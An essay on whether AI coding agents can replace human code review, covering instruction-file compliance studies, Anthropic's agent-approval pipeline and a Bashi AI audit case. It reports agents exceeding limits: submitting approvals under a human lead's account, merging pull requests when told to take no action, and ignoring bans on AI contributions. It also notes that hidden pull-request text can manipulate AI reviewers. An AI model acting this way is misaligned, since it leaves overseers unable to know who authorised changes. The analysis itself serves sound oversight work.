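Suppose the payment provider starts confirming charges an hour late. The shop's code hasn't changed and its tests still pass, but customers are paying twice. An agent with access to the code and logs might well find the loop that retries charges. But if the explanation lies in a phone call between finance and the provider last week, somebody has to connect that call with the loop. A developer who had reviewed the retry code could do that quickly. Without one, the team must first discover that the loop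 exists, while the shop keeps charging customers twice.

Regenerating the program wouldn't necessarily help either. If the specification requires only that checkout be reliable, a new version may contain the same mistake. Someone would first have to understand what went wrong and add the missing requirement.

The people who build agents also seem to have doubts. In the survey, 84 percent favoured writing down recurring knowledge, while 67 percent rated keeping software easy to regenerate as effective and 54 percent said the same of returning maintenance to AI. Lyu and colleagues conclude that comprehension debt remains unsolved.

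Neither side of the argument requires everyone to understand everything. For an internal report that a team can rerun after a mistake, it may be enough to ask an agent about the code when questions come up. For payments, where a wrong guess costs customers money while the team investigates, at least two people should understand how the code handles failure before it goes live. Having one of them review the change is a fairly easy way to do that, provided the reviewer reads it closely enough to explain it afterwards.

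## Can a project's norms be enforced without human reviewers?

Software tools can enforce formatting without human reviewers. Agents can also apply many written conventions, although studies published in 2026 found that they ignore a large share. The hard cases are judgements nobody has written down, such as whether a feature belongs in the product. When three AI reviewers examined changes to the rules that projects write for agents, each found less than 4 percent of the concerns people had raised.

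### Formatting, conventions and judgement

A program can check formatting, such as spacing and line length, and can usually fix it. Written conventions might require programmers to use a shared retry helper or to add a test with every bug fix. Checking these takes some understanding of the code, but anyone can look up the rule. Other norms exist only as judgements that experienced members make about design, scope and what the project should include. In the payment example, the payments team may firmly believe that the shop should never charge a card again without asking the customer, but may never have had a reason to write that down.

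General good practice doesn't determine a particular project's norms. Google's *Style Guides and Rules* treats "good" code as partly subjective, since one organisation may want code that uses little memory while another has different priorities. A model trained on millions of public programs still has to find out which kind of project it is working on.

### How Google's reviewers maintain norms

The employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that future developers had to be able to learn from the code. The company was moving from a research codebase, suited to quick prototypes, to one that other engineers would have to maintain. All 44 engineers the researchers surveyed agreed that review was valuable at Google, but only two said that the comments on their recent change had found a bug. Sadowski and colleagues reported that the developers expected project leads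 in particular to maintain norms, along with a group called readability reviewers.

Readability is Google's certification that an engineer knows a programming language and the company's way of using it. Each change must have an author or reviewer who holds it for the language used. To earn it, engineers submit their code to a mentor drawn at random from a pool until they have written enough good code. *Readability*, an essay on the practice, estimates that a third to a half of Google's staff hold it in their main language.

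The certification system has people who have learned the norms enforce them, but it can be slow. An engineer writing on DZone described a team that was repeatedly delayed because none of its members were certified in JavaScript, so it had to ask other teams to approve its changes.

Certification doesn't cover everything a reviewer may object to. Google's guide for reviewers, which Slab reproduces, lets them refuse a well-designed change if it adds a feature they don't want in their system. No style guide could list all such features in advance.

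### What tools took over before agents

Formatters rewrite code to a standard layout, and linters search it for patterns that break a rule. By 2018, Google's analysis system ran 110 analysers on code in more than 30 languages, and five of them could host hundreds of further checks. Teams could also add checks for their own projects. The automated checks let reviewers concentrate on whether the code was understandable instead of on trivial points.

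People still decided which automated rules were worth having. Sadowski and colleagues describe a "Not useful" button that authors and reviewers could click on any finding. Google fixed or disabled analysers that got too many clicks, and the researchers considered this feedback critical to developers' trust.

Formatters solve only a small part of the problem, since few of the maintainability issues that reviewers find concern layout. Even with automatic formatting, code review took thousands of developer-years annually at Google, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024). The paper introduced AutoCommenter, a language model system that flagged code breaking the company's written best practices, including ones that a linter couldn't check. Developers resolved about 40 percent of its comments. AutoCommenter was an early sign that a model could apply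 conventions meant for people if they were written down.

### Writing the rules down for agents

Projects now give agents their conventions in instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent's software finds the file when a session starts and adds its text to the model's prompt, where it stays while the agent works. Developers then don't have to repeat the rules in every session.

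Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026 and found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3 percent. Among these projects, the median project's instructions were 818 words long. About three quarters had rules on code conventions, and nearly half told agents to verify their work before declaring it done. The shares by topic are approximate because language models did most of the sorting, and a human reviewer often disagreed with them about a rule's topic.

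Zarzycki points out that human contributors learn a project's norms through review, but agents often start without that history. The files only partly make up for this. About 74 percent of the directives came with no reason, and only about one project in ten cited an incident or other evidence for any of its rules. An agent that reads "use the retry helper" has to guess when the rule applies to refunds, whereas a person who learned in review that the shop once charged 300 customers twice would know why the rule exists and could work out when it applies.

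### Do agents follow the files?

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of edits) by agents in 268 repositories. They extracted 14,902 candidate instructions, of which at most 44 percent were clear, concrete and checkable from the files an agent produced. "Run the linter" is clear, but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent ran it. The researchers had a language model write a checking script for each remaining instruction, which left 2,053 instructions they could test on at least one commit.

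On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8 percent of the commits it applied to, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54 percent of the instructions every time and never followed 37 percent. Many of these instructions applied to only one commit, but among instructions that applied to at least five, 86 percent were still followed either every time or never.

The average is rough, because only 71 percent of the 94 scripts that one researcher inspected correctly tested their instruction. Some of the faulty scripts were too strict because they treated an example in the file as a requirement, and others passed a commit by default. The study also didn't compare these agents with agents that hadn't seen the file, so they might have followed some rules without it.

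Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, avoided that last problem by adding a rule that no agent would follow by habit. The rule required the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. They tried four wordings of the rule on 86 tasks and counted a session as compliant only if every affected function had the comment.

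| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you…" | "Never… without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Even the best model broke a simple rule in more than a fifth of sessions. The stronger Claude model was much less sensitive to wording, which suggests compliance will improve with better models. But one odd rule can't represent everything in an instruction file, and the two weakest results come from open-weight models running in different agent software, which may partly explain them.

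Agents did worst on rules that required them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects' policies about AI contributions. Without a reminder, none of them complied with rules to refuse the work or hand it over. Quoting the ban in the prompt left refusals at zero for three agents and raised GPT-5.5's rate only to 10 percent. Agents did better on rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, and quoting the rule raised disclosure to about three quarters for two agents. One reason for the failures is that agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder. That doesn't fully explain them, because agents usually did the forbidden work even when the prompt quoted the ban. Human reviewers enforce this kind of norm when they decline an unwanted feature.

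*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that instruction files have no built-in way to confirm that an agent obeyed them. A team without reviewers may therefore not notice when an agent breaks a rule. One remedy is to write automated checks for the rules that a program can test. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a tool called ContextCov that did this and reached 88.3 percent compliance, compared with 67 percent when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

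### Do the files improve the work?

Instruction files have done little to help agents pass tests. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents on real programming tasks with and without the files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, and files written by models lowered it slightly. Neither change was statistically significant, but costs rose by about 20 percent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a smaller study of three Python repositories, also found no measurable gain in correctness.

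But the files do change how agents work, even if they rarely change whether the code runs. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Tests are the wrong measure of whether a file transmits norms, so records of what agents did are more relevant.

### Reviewing the rules themselves

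A mistake in an instruction file can affect every later change an agent makes, so somebody ought to review the file carefully. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 repositories. Only 27.6 percent received a substantive review comment about the instructions. In 949 of the pull requests, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file. Most of the instruction-file edits arrived alongside other changes, which competed for the reviewers' attention.

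To find out what people object to, the researchers sorted review comments into 16 kinds of concern without seeing who wrote them. Human reviewers had raised 1,987 concerns. Two people then checked each one against the project and the web, asking whether the author later changed the text, how the author replied, and whether the reviewer was right. They discarded 25 as mistaken and kept 1,962.

The researchers could restore 446 of the pull requests, with 1,912 concerns, to their state at the time of review. They ran the built-in review functions of three products on these pull requests: Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each had the full repository but no web access. Two human judges credited an AI reviewer with catching a concern only if they could quote a passage in which it raised the same concern and took the same side.

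| Concern about the instructions | Raised by people | Found by OpenCode | Found by Claude Code | Found by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A fact about the project is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| The text adds nothing useful | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A command, path or link doesn't work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| It refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
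| All 16 kinds | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

Together the three found 132 concerns, or 6.9 percent. They missed all 32 complaints that the text was aimed at the wrong reader, for example at a human maintainer instead of the agent. One file mentioned a directory that didn't exist. A human reviewer objected, but OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly.

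### Why the scores are so much lower than on code

Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of any test for whether a rule is true, necessary or up to date. An AI reviewer can't check whether a project needs a sentence the way it can check code by running it. This probably explains some of the misses, especially the missed complaints about useless text, but it can't explain all of them. The best reviewers also missed 125 of the 134 broken commands, paths and links, many of which an agent with access to the repository could have checked.

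Low effort was one factor, as nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and didn't address the instructions at all. The AI reviewer may also load the file it is judging as its own instructions, which would make it less likely to flag problems in them.

The benchmark's design also lowers the scores. A third of the human concerns were about something missing, and careful readers of the same file might each name a different omission. An AI reviewer would get no credit for correctly naming one that the humans hadn't raised. The nearest comparison on code is c-CRAB, where single tools scored between 20 and 32 percent. But c-CRAB left out comments that no test could check, while the instruction-file benchmark kept the vague and debatable ones too. CRBugBench is even less comparable because it uses known bugs.

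One of the paper's examples of AI error is also doubtful. Two of the AI reviewers recommended Java 25 as the latest version with long-term support, after a person had confirmed that the latest was Java 21. The paper calls this an invention, but Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so the models may have applied later knowledge to an older change.

The study ran each product once, with models that their makers have since replaced. More importantly, it tested whether AI reviewers can judge a rule, not whether they can apply one. An AI reviewer that can't tell whether "use the retry helper" is a good rule might still spot every change that breaks it. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about enforcement in ordinary code. Better evidence comes from METR's maintainers, who rejected some working patches for ignoring project standards, and from CRBugBench, where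 people did better on maintainability issues.

### Where new norms come from

The instruction-file study reveals more about how projects make rules, because human reviewers were making them in many of their comments. A reviewer at LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, objected to giving Copilot rules that a linter already enforced. At BuildBuddy, a reviewer wanted general guidance in the existing contributor guide instead of in new editor-specific files. A reviewer at Quarkus, a Java framework, asked whether the project wanted AI to use a certain feature at all. Each reviewer proposed a policy that apparently didn't exist until someone saw a change and disliked it.

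Disagreement can also reveal that people hold different norms. Some of the teams that Sadowski and colleagues studied expected authors to finish most of the design before review, while others wanted to discuss the design during it, which caused friction. Such arguments are unpleasant, but they can show a team that it needs a rule.

Suppose the payment retry goes to two human reviewers. One thinks the shop should try again automatically, and the other thinks it should ask the customer. They argue, consult the finance department, and agree on a norm for the project that code may repeat a charge only if every attempt carries the same label. If an AI reviewer approves the retry instead, the two people never learn that they disagree. The next agent to work on refunds finds the retry loop in the checkout code and may copy it.

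An AI reviewer can infer conventions from the existing code as well as the instruction file, and it would probably notice that every other module uses the helper. This works less well when the code contains two competing patterns, because the code doesn't show which one the team wants to stop using. It works worst for things the maintainers have decided against. A rejected feature leaves no trace in the code, so an agent can't tell from the code that it is proposing something they already refused.

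This argument relies on examples and what seems plausible. None of these studies followed norms from the first disagreement to the settled rule, or measured how many fewer norms a team makes when people stop reviewing.

### Can teams record more of their norms?

The obvious reply is that teams should write down more of their norms. Monperrus argues that agents can already enforce consistent names, customary ways of using a library and documentation conventions. Agents also don't get tired or leave the company. Human reviewers enforce norms inconsistently too, as METR's baseline of human-written patches showed. Teams do keep their records up to date to some extent. Zarzycki found that four in five sets of instructions had changed since their creation.

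Recording a project's norms would recover much of what is lost without human reviewers. Refused features are often discussed in old pull requests, which an agent could search. Yang and colleagues propose an AI reviewer that does this, fixes simple faults itself, and asks a maintainer specific questions when a judgement is needed. They haven't built it, and it would need to recognise which changes require a decision that no rule covers. The three products failed at something close to this, though nobody had designed them for it.

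Written rules also go out of date, and agents may follow them anyway. In an experiment in Xu and Wu's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file over the existing code in about 90 percent of choices. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions made the agents follow the code 91 percent of the time, up from 4 percent. But in a project that had just changed its rules and not yet updated its code, the same sentence could lead agents to follow the outdated code.

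The larger difficulty is that people can record only the norms they are aware of, and they often notice a norm when a change violates it. Monperrus concedes that replacing human review could reduce the informal conversations that spread tacit knowledge and team culture, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to preserve them. These practices could also lead to new rules if the people involved look at what the agents are building. A team could also have a person read every edit to the instruction file and a sample of ordinary changes, looking for things that no rule forbids but somebody on the team would have refused.

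## What happens when a team lets agents approve most changes?

A team that moves most of its reviewing to agents can merge far more changes without having to revert a larger share of them, according to Anthropic's Claude Code team. Its merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. However, Anthropic sells coding agents, and a low revert rate doesn't show who authorised a change. At the startup Bashi AI, the only approval for 71 of 263 merges was one that an agent had submitted under the technical lead's name.

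### Monperrus's case against human review

Monperrus made the general argument for such a system in June 2026. He ran no new experiment and drew on earlier research.

He argues that agents can do everything code review is meant to do. They can check every change for defects without tiring, and they can read the whole file, its history and its tests, while a person usually reads only the diff. They can enforce naming and documentation conventions, and when a change merges, they can write an explanation that he considers more reliable than a busy colleague's remarks.

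As a compromise, teams usually let agents write the code but require people to review it. Monperrus calls this a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing an error that is almost impossible to see in a diff, and people approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. Agents also produce code faster than people can read it, so the queue grows and reviewers under pressure read even less carefully.

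Monperrus's last claim is that, for routine changes, the time and delay of human review already outweigh its benefits. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. The time and delay stay the same as agents improve, while fewer defects remain that only a person would catch.

By routine changes he means small features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. They would also step in when an agent reported uncertainty or when a change depended on requirements that no agent had seen. That last exception is hard to apply. The payment retry, for example, looks like a routine reliability fix, and nobody would know that it depended on the provider's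 behaviour after a timeout unless they thought to ask.

### Which premises hold up

The evidence that agents can find defects is much stronger than the evidence that they can spread knowledge or maintain a project's norms. AI reviewers find most of the known bugs in open-source code, including many that people missed, although they do worse on private code.

Monperrus also expects the objection that only people can judge whether a change suits a system's design, for example whether it duplicates existing code. He replies that reviewers rarely make such judgements and that design documents are a better place for them. But the company reviewers whom Mäntylä and Lassenius studied often objected to structure, including duplicated functions, and a design document is unlikely to mention a function as small as a retry helper.

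METR's experiment with maintainers showed that he overstates the case that human review gives no real assurance. His source for the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code is Czerwonka and colleagues' 2015 paper, which predates coding agents.

Many developers say they can't keep up with reviews, which supports the claim that human review doesn't scale. But a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton suggests that volume is only part of the problem. The paper followed 718 firms as they adopted coding agents, according to an AI-written summary, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). The firms wrote about 30 percent more lines of code but didn't complete significantly more of the tasks in their tracking software. Pull requests stayed about the same size, yet reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes to each one.

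If reviewers were only short of time, they would probably ask for fewer changes. The increase in requests suggests that agents' first drafts needed more correction. If so, dropping human review would shorten the queue but leave the faults in the code. However, the data are observational, and some firms may have adopted stricter approval rules after outages, which could also have increased the requests.

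Whether human review is worth its cost depends on how much harm a missed bug would do. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain a bug, and reviewers catch bugs at the rates in CRBugBench. An AI reviewer alone finds about 14 for roughly $300. Adding human reviewers raises the total to about 16. If each human review takes half an hour and an hour costs $100, having people review all 100 changes costs $5,000, or $2,500 for each additional bug found.

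That isn't worth the money if the bug misaligns a chart in an internal report. In the payment example, up to 20 customers a day could pay twice. If each double charge costs the shop $50 to sort out, catching the bug pays for itself within three days. These figures are only illustrative and leave out everything people contribute besides finding bugs, but they support Monperrus on cheap mistakes and his critics on expensive ones.

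His plan also relies on agents to ask for help when they need it. He concedes that a model may silently approve a change when a person would have expressed doubt, and suggests requiring several agents to agree. That helps less if the agents miss the same defects, as different models often do. He also concedes that text hidden in a pull request could manipulate an AI reviewer, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

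### How the Claude Code team approves a change

Claude writes about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team checks that code.

The checks begin before there is a pull request. The team gives Claude a way to check its work, such as a set of tests or a screenshot to compare with the design. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Most changes have had at least one round of review and repair before anyone asks a person to look at them.

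After the pull request opens, the required automated checks test the code on several platforms and confirm that it builds. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the findings that survive appear in order of severity. A separate AI review looks for security problems. A failed check or an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. An agent commonly handles the follow-up too. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes a problem a reviewer has raised before the pull request's author gets back to it.

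A classifier then reads the change and decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists these parts as billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the automated checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, so changes in the lowest tier merge without human approval.

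Next, a merge queue runs the checks again on the latest shared code with the change added. This catches changes that work separately but fail together. After the merge, the new code sits behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without another edit. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers who have chosen the latest version, and finally those on the stable version. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag, fix the fault or revert the change.

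The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person can be the author, so a change can meet this goal without any independent human review. The team tracks how many approvals and comments people give and how long changes wait for a person, and tries to reduce all three without raising the rate of reverts or incidents.

In March, Anthropic had described a more limited role for its AI reviewer, with approval left to people. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16 to 54 percent. Anthropic also recommends a more cautious approach to customers than its Claude Code team follows. *AI in the PR review loop* tells them to require approval from a code owner, the person or group responsible for that part of the code.

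### What the team's figures show

The share of pull requests that were reverted fell, but the number may not have. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50, or 5 percent. If it merged 2,000 in September and the share fell by 40 percent, to 3 percent, it reverted 60. The process would be more reliable per change, but users might still have encountered slightly more bad changes.

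There was no control group, so the figures can't show that the review process caused the improvement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, and a better model could have reduced mistakes under any process. The team may also have split its work into smaller changes, which would increase the number of merges and make each one less likely to fail. And unless the team counted reverts over the same length of time after each merge, faults in September's changes had less time to be found before Wang's account appeared in October.

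Feature flags also make the revert rate harder to interpret. If an engineer uses a flag to switch off a faulty feature, the team has withdrawn a bad change without a revert. A team that relies more on flags can therefore lower its revert rate while making just as many mistakes.

Anthropic also benefits if other companies believe that AI can review code at this scale. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company launched Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub, about six weeks after Wang's account. The figures are still some evidence that removing human reviewers did not let through many obviously broken changes, because those would probably have raised the revert rate, and the team would have had little reason to publish a higher rate.

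The team also disclosed some failures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight, and that the AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. InfoQ adds that the team acknowledges it is still missing a control, and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the code.

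paddo reports that the team responded to the endless review by capping reviews at three rounds, after which the reviewer asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns each past incident into a test for the AI reviewer. If someone wants to change the reviewer's instructions, tools or model, the new version has to score higher on those tests. Human reviewers often lack such a way to learn from missed defects, although the tests can include only failures that somebody noticed.

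The blogger Paddo mainly objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so the votes aren't independent. Paddo's logs contain 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug that Claude then confirmed. One such bug counted a refund twice after a payment provider timed out. About a quarter of all the second models' findings were wrong.

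These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. A single large pull request produced 12 of the 29 cases, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. Paddo also did not run a second Claude review for comparison, so the same model might have caught some of the bugs on another look.

### Sorting changes by risk

The Claude Code team's classifier is an example of risk-based review. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) defines this as sending people the changes where a mistake would do serious harm and letting low-risk changes through with light or automated review. This approach follows from the cost calculation for the chart and the payment, and is close to what Monperrus proposes.

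Risk-based review makes AI approval look good in simple comparisons. Scott reports in *Intercom AI approved code ships five times faster with fewer reverts* that the software company Intercom ships AI-approved pull requests five times faster and reverts fewer of them. But if a risk score decides which changes go to the AI, the AI gets the easy ones. Suppose 2 percent of low-risk changes and 8 percent of high-risk changes need a revert no matter who reviews them. An AI that approved only low-risk changes would seem four times as reliable as the people who approved the high-risk ones.

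Other teams don't sort at all. In *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* (Atomic Object, April 2026), a developer describes a client's team that started allowing any change to be merged once an AI tool approved it. The developer had enjoyed learning about unfamiliar parts of the system and other people's preferences through reviews, and was sad to lose that.

Sorting works only if the classifier recognises the risk. A rule that a person must review every change to payment files would catch the retry loop in the checkout. But suppose the agent instead changes the shop's general networking code to retry every failed request twice. The diff doesn't mention payments or edit a payment file, but the checkout uses that code and can now charge customers twice. A classifier that looks only at file names would put the change in the lowest tier.

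A team can check its classifier by having people review a random sample of the changes it exempted from human review. If reviewers find serious problems in 3 of 100, the team can estimate how many it is missing overall and decide whether it can accept that. A low revert rate can't replace this check, because a bug that charges customers twice might go unnoticed for months.

### Outages and stricter approval

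An outage is good evidence against agent approval if investigators can show that a change merged without independent review, that the change caused the failure, and that a reviewer would probably have caught the problem. The involvement of automation isn't enough to show any of this. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automated management of internet addresses removed the address of one of its database services and disrupted much of its cloud platform. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the published cause was a defect in that automation, not AI-written code. Two automated processes interfered with each other because of the order in which they ran, a type of bug that human reviewers can easily miss too.

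Some firms in Chen and Stratton's data may have responded to outages by requiring more human sign-off. That wouldn't show that missing review had caused the outages. A company may add an approval step because it is quick to introduce and easy to explain to customers, whether or not an approver would have noticed the fault.

### Why authorisation needs a second person

An AI reviewer wouldn't authorise a change the way a second person does, even if it found every bug. Separation of duties, which requires a second person to approve each change, protects a product against one person's carelessness, dishonesty or stolen password. It also means someone other than the author has accepted responsibility for the change and can explain why they approved it.

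Monperrus acknowledges that an automated approval leaves an accountability gap when a change causes harm. He thinks ethical scrutiny belongs in deciding what the software should do and in monitoring it after release, rather than in code review. But requirements don't always include every important decision. The decision to charge a card again after a timeout arose only when the agent wrote the code.

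At Anthropic, engineers who want to know about a change now ask Claude before they look for its author. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* argues that asking who made a change is no longer enough, because Claude assisted with all of them. People should instead ask what they need to know, such as what caused a fault or why the team made a decision. Claude may well be able to find the explanation, but it can't take responsibility for the decision. Under the motto "You land it, you own it", the Claude Code team leaves that responsibility with the person who merges the change.

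Having a person approve the finished change may not give anyone much control either. Photoroom's *Senior Claude reviewer is not a good use of engineering talent* argues that when a serious system fails, customers and regulators will want to know which person or team is responsible, and won't accept "the workflow" as an answer. But by the time an engineer sees a finished change, rejecting it seems like holding everyone up. An engineer who can only approve at the end is responsible for work they didn't shape. On this view, the person approving the payment retry should have helped decide, before the agent wrote any code, what happens after a timeout.

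Reviewers also want someone to be responsible for a change after it merges. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues were more likely to postpone, reject or closely audit an agent's pull request if they couldn't see a person behind it. The researchers call the missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply whatever the contributor left out. These findings come from self-reports and reactions to scenarios, so they may not match what reviewers do in practice.

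### What Bashi AI's records couldn't show

Bashi AI's engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers. The team required every pull request to pass an automated check and have approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 to 16 October 2026, people and agents made 263 merges into the main code, excluding automatic dependency updates, and all of them met both requirements.

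For 192 of them, the approval came from one of the two engineers' accounts. For the other 71, or 27 percent, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and saved transcripts showed that an agent had submitted every one. In 57 of those, GitHub's record showed one colleague approving another's work, but a marker on the change showed that an agent had helped write it, and another agent had submitted the approval.

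The 71 approvals don't prove that Manji ignored 71 changes, since some of the decisions were his own, but nobody can now tell which.

| Question about a change | What the records showed | What they couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The account that opened the pull request, and sometimes an agent's marker | How much an agent wrote |
| Who read it? | In transcripts, an AI review before the approval | What any person had read |
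| Who approved it? | Manji's account, the time and the exact version | Whether Manji or an agent decided |
| Who merged it? | The account and, in most cases, the agent that gave the command | Whose instruction the agent was following |

The transcripts were on Manji's computer and disappeared after about 30 days. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the product that customers use.

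The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts don't necessarily mean that a person read the code either. One of the engineers used agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided what to post. When asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they had read and understood every changed line, the two engineers answered 3 and 4. Both said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. One review found a test that had passed the automated check but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine.

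The evidence comes from one small company, Bashi AI, and includes only two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, managed the engineers he surveyed and wrote the study with Claude's help. No auditor has yet assessed the evidence. But his central finding doesn't depend on the company's size, because any team whose agents work through people's accounts will have the same gap in its records.

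### Separate accounts for agents

Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, so that the record at least separates agents' actions from people's. On GitHub, the team also needs to make sure that only people's approvals count, because an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The team can list only people as code owners and require a code owner's approval. Agents can still comment, recommend approval and carry out the merge.

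The person's approval has to come through an account that no agent can use. If an agent writes in the record that Manji agreed, the note doesn't prove that Manji did. For the same reason, only people should be able to change the approval rules. Written instructions failed to provide such a limit at Bashi AI in August, when an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team found out only by chance.

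A team should also decide what an approval means. It might mean that a person read every line, or only that a person checked the AI reviewer's findings and accepted the risk. Either can be reasonable, but an auditor or customer who sees "approved" will probably assume the first. Separate accounts make it possible to ask the right person what they read, but can't ensure that the person read it carefully.

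Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account. He planned to change this before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals agents had submitted.

### What rules and platforms require

Bashi AI's audit didn't strictly require a second person to approve changes. Manji explains that the SOC 2 criterion on changes calls for a company to authorise, test and approve them in a controlled way, but doesn't prescribe how. Instead of promising a second person's approval, a company could presumably use a risk-based process, as long as it described the process honestly and followed it. Bashi AI's problem was that its records suggested a two-person control that may not have operated.

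SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering on its way to users, is more specific. Under its draft requirements for source code, two trusted persons must agree to changes to protected branches, according to Manji. An AI reviewer could satisfy a rule that requires only a review, but not this one, because it isn't a person. If a developer and an agent agreed to a change, only one person would have agreed to it, however good the agent's review was.

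GitHub's rules protect a second person's role in review, but they also give Copilot a larger one. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* bars people from approving work they have assigned to Copilot. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. A few days later, it let administrators count Copilot's approvals towards the required number.

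GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if someone edits the change afterwards. GitHub had earlier interviewed developers and concluded that AI was no replacement for human judgement, because someone has to weigh trade-offs against an organisation's goals. Administrators who agree can restrict Copilot's approvals to files where those trade-offs matter less.

Many open-source projects still want a person involved. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories they examined. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed contributions made with AI, and 74 percent required human involvement. That involvement can be a contributor checking an agent's work before submitting it, so it isn't necessarily independent review. A project that wants a second person's judgement has to ask for it explicitly and count only approvals from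 people.
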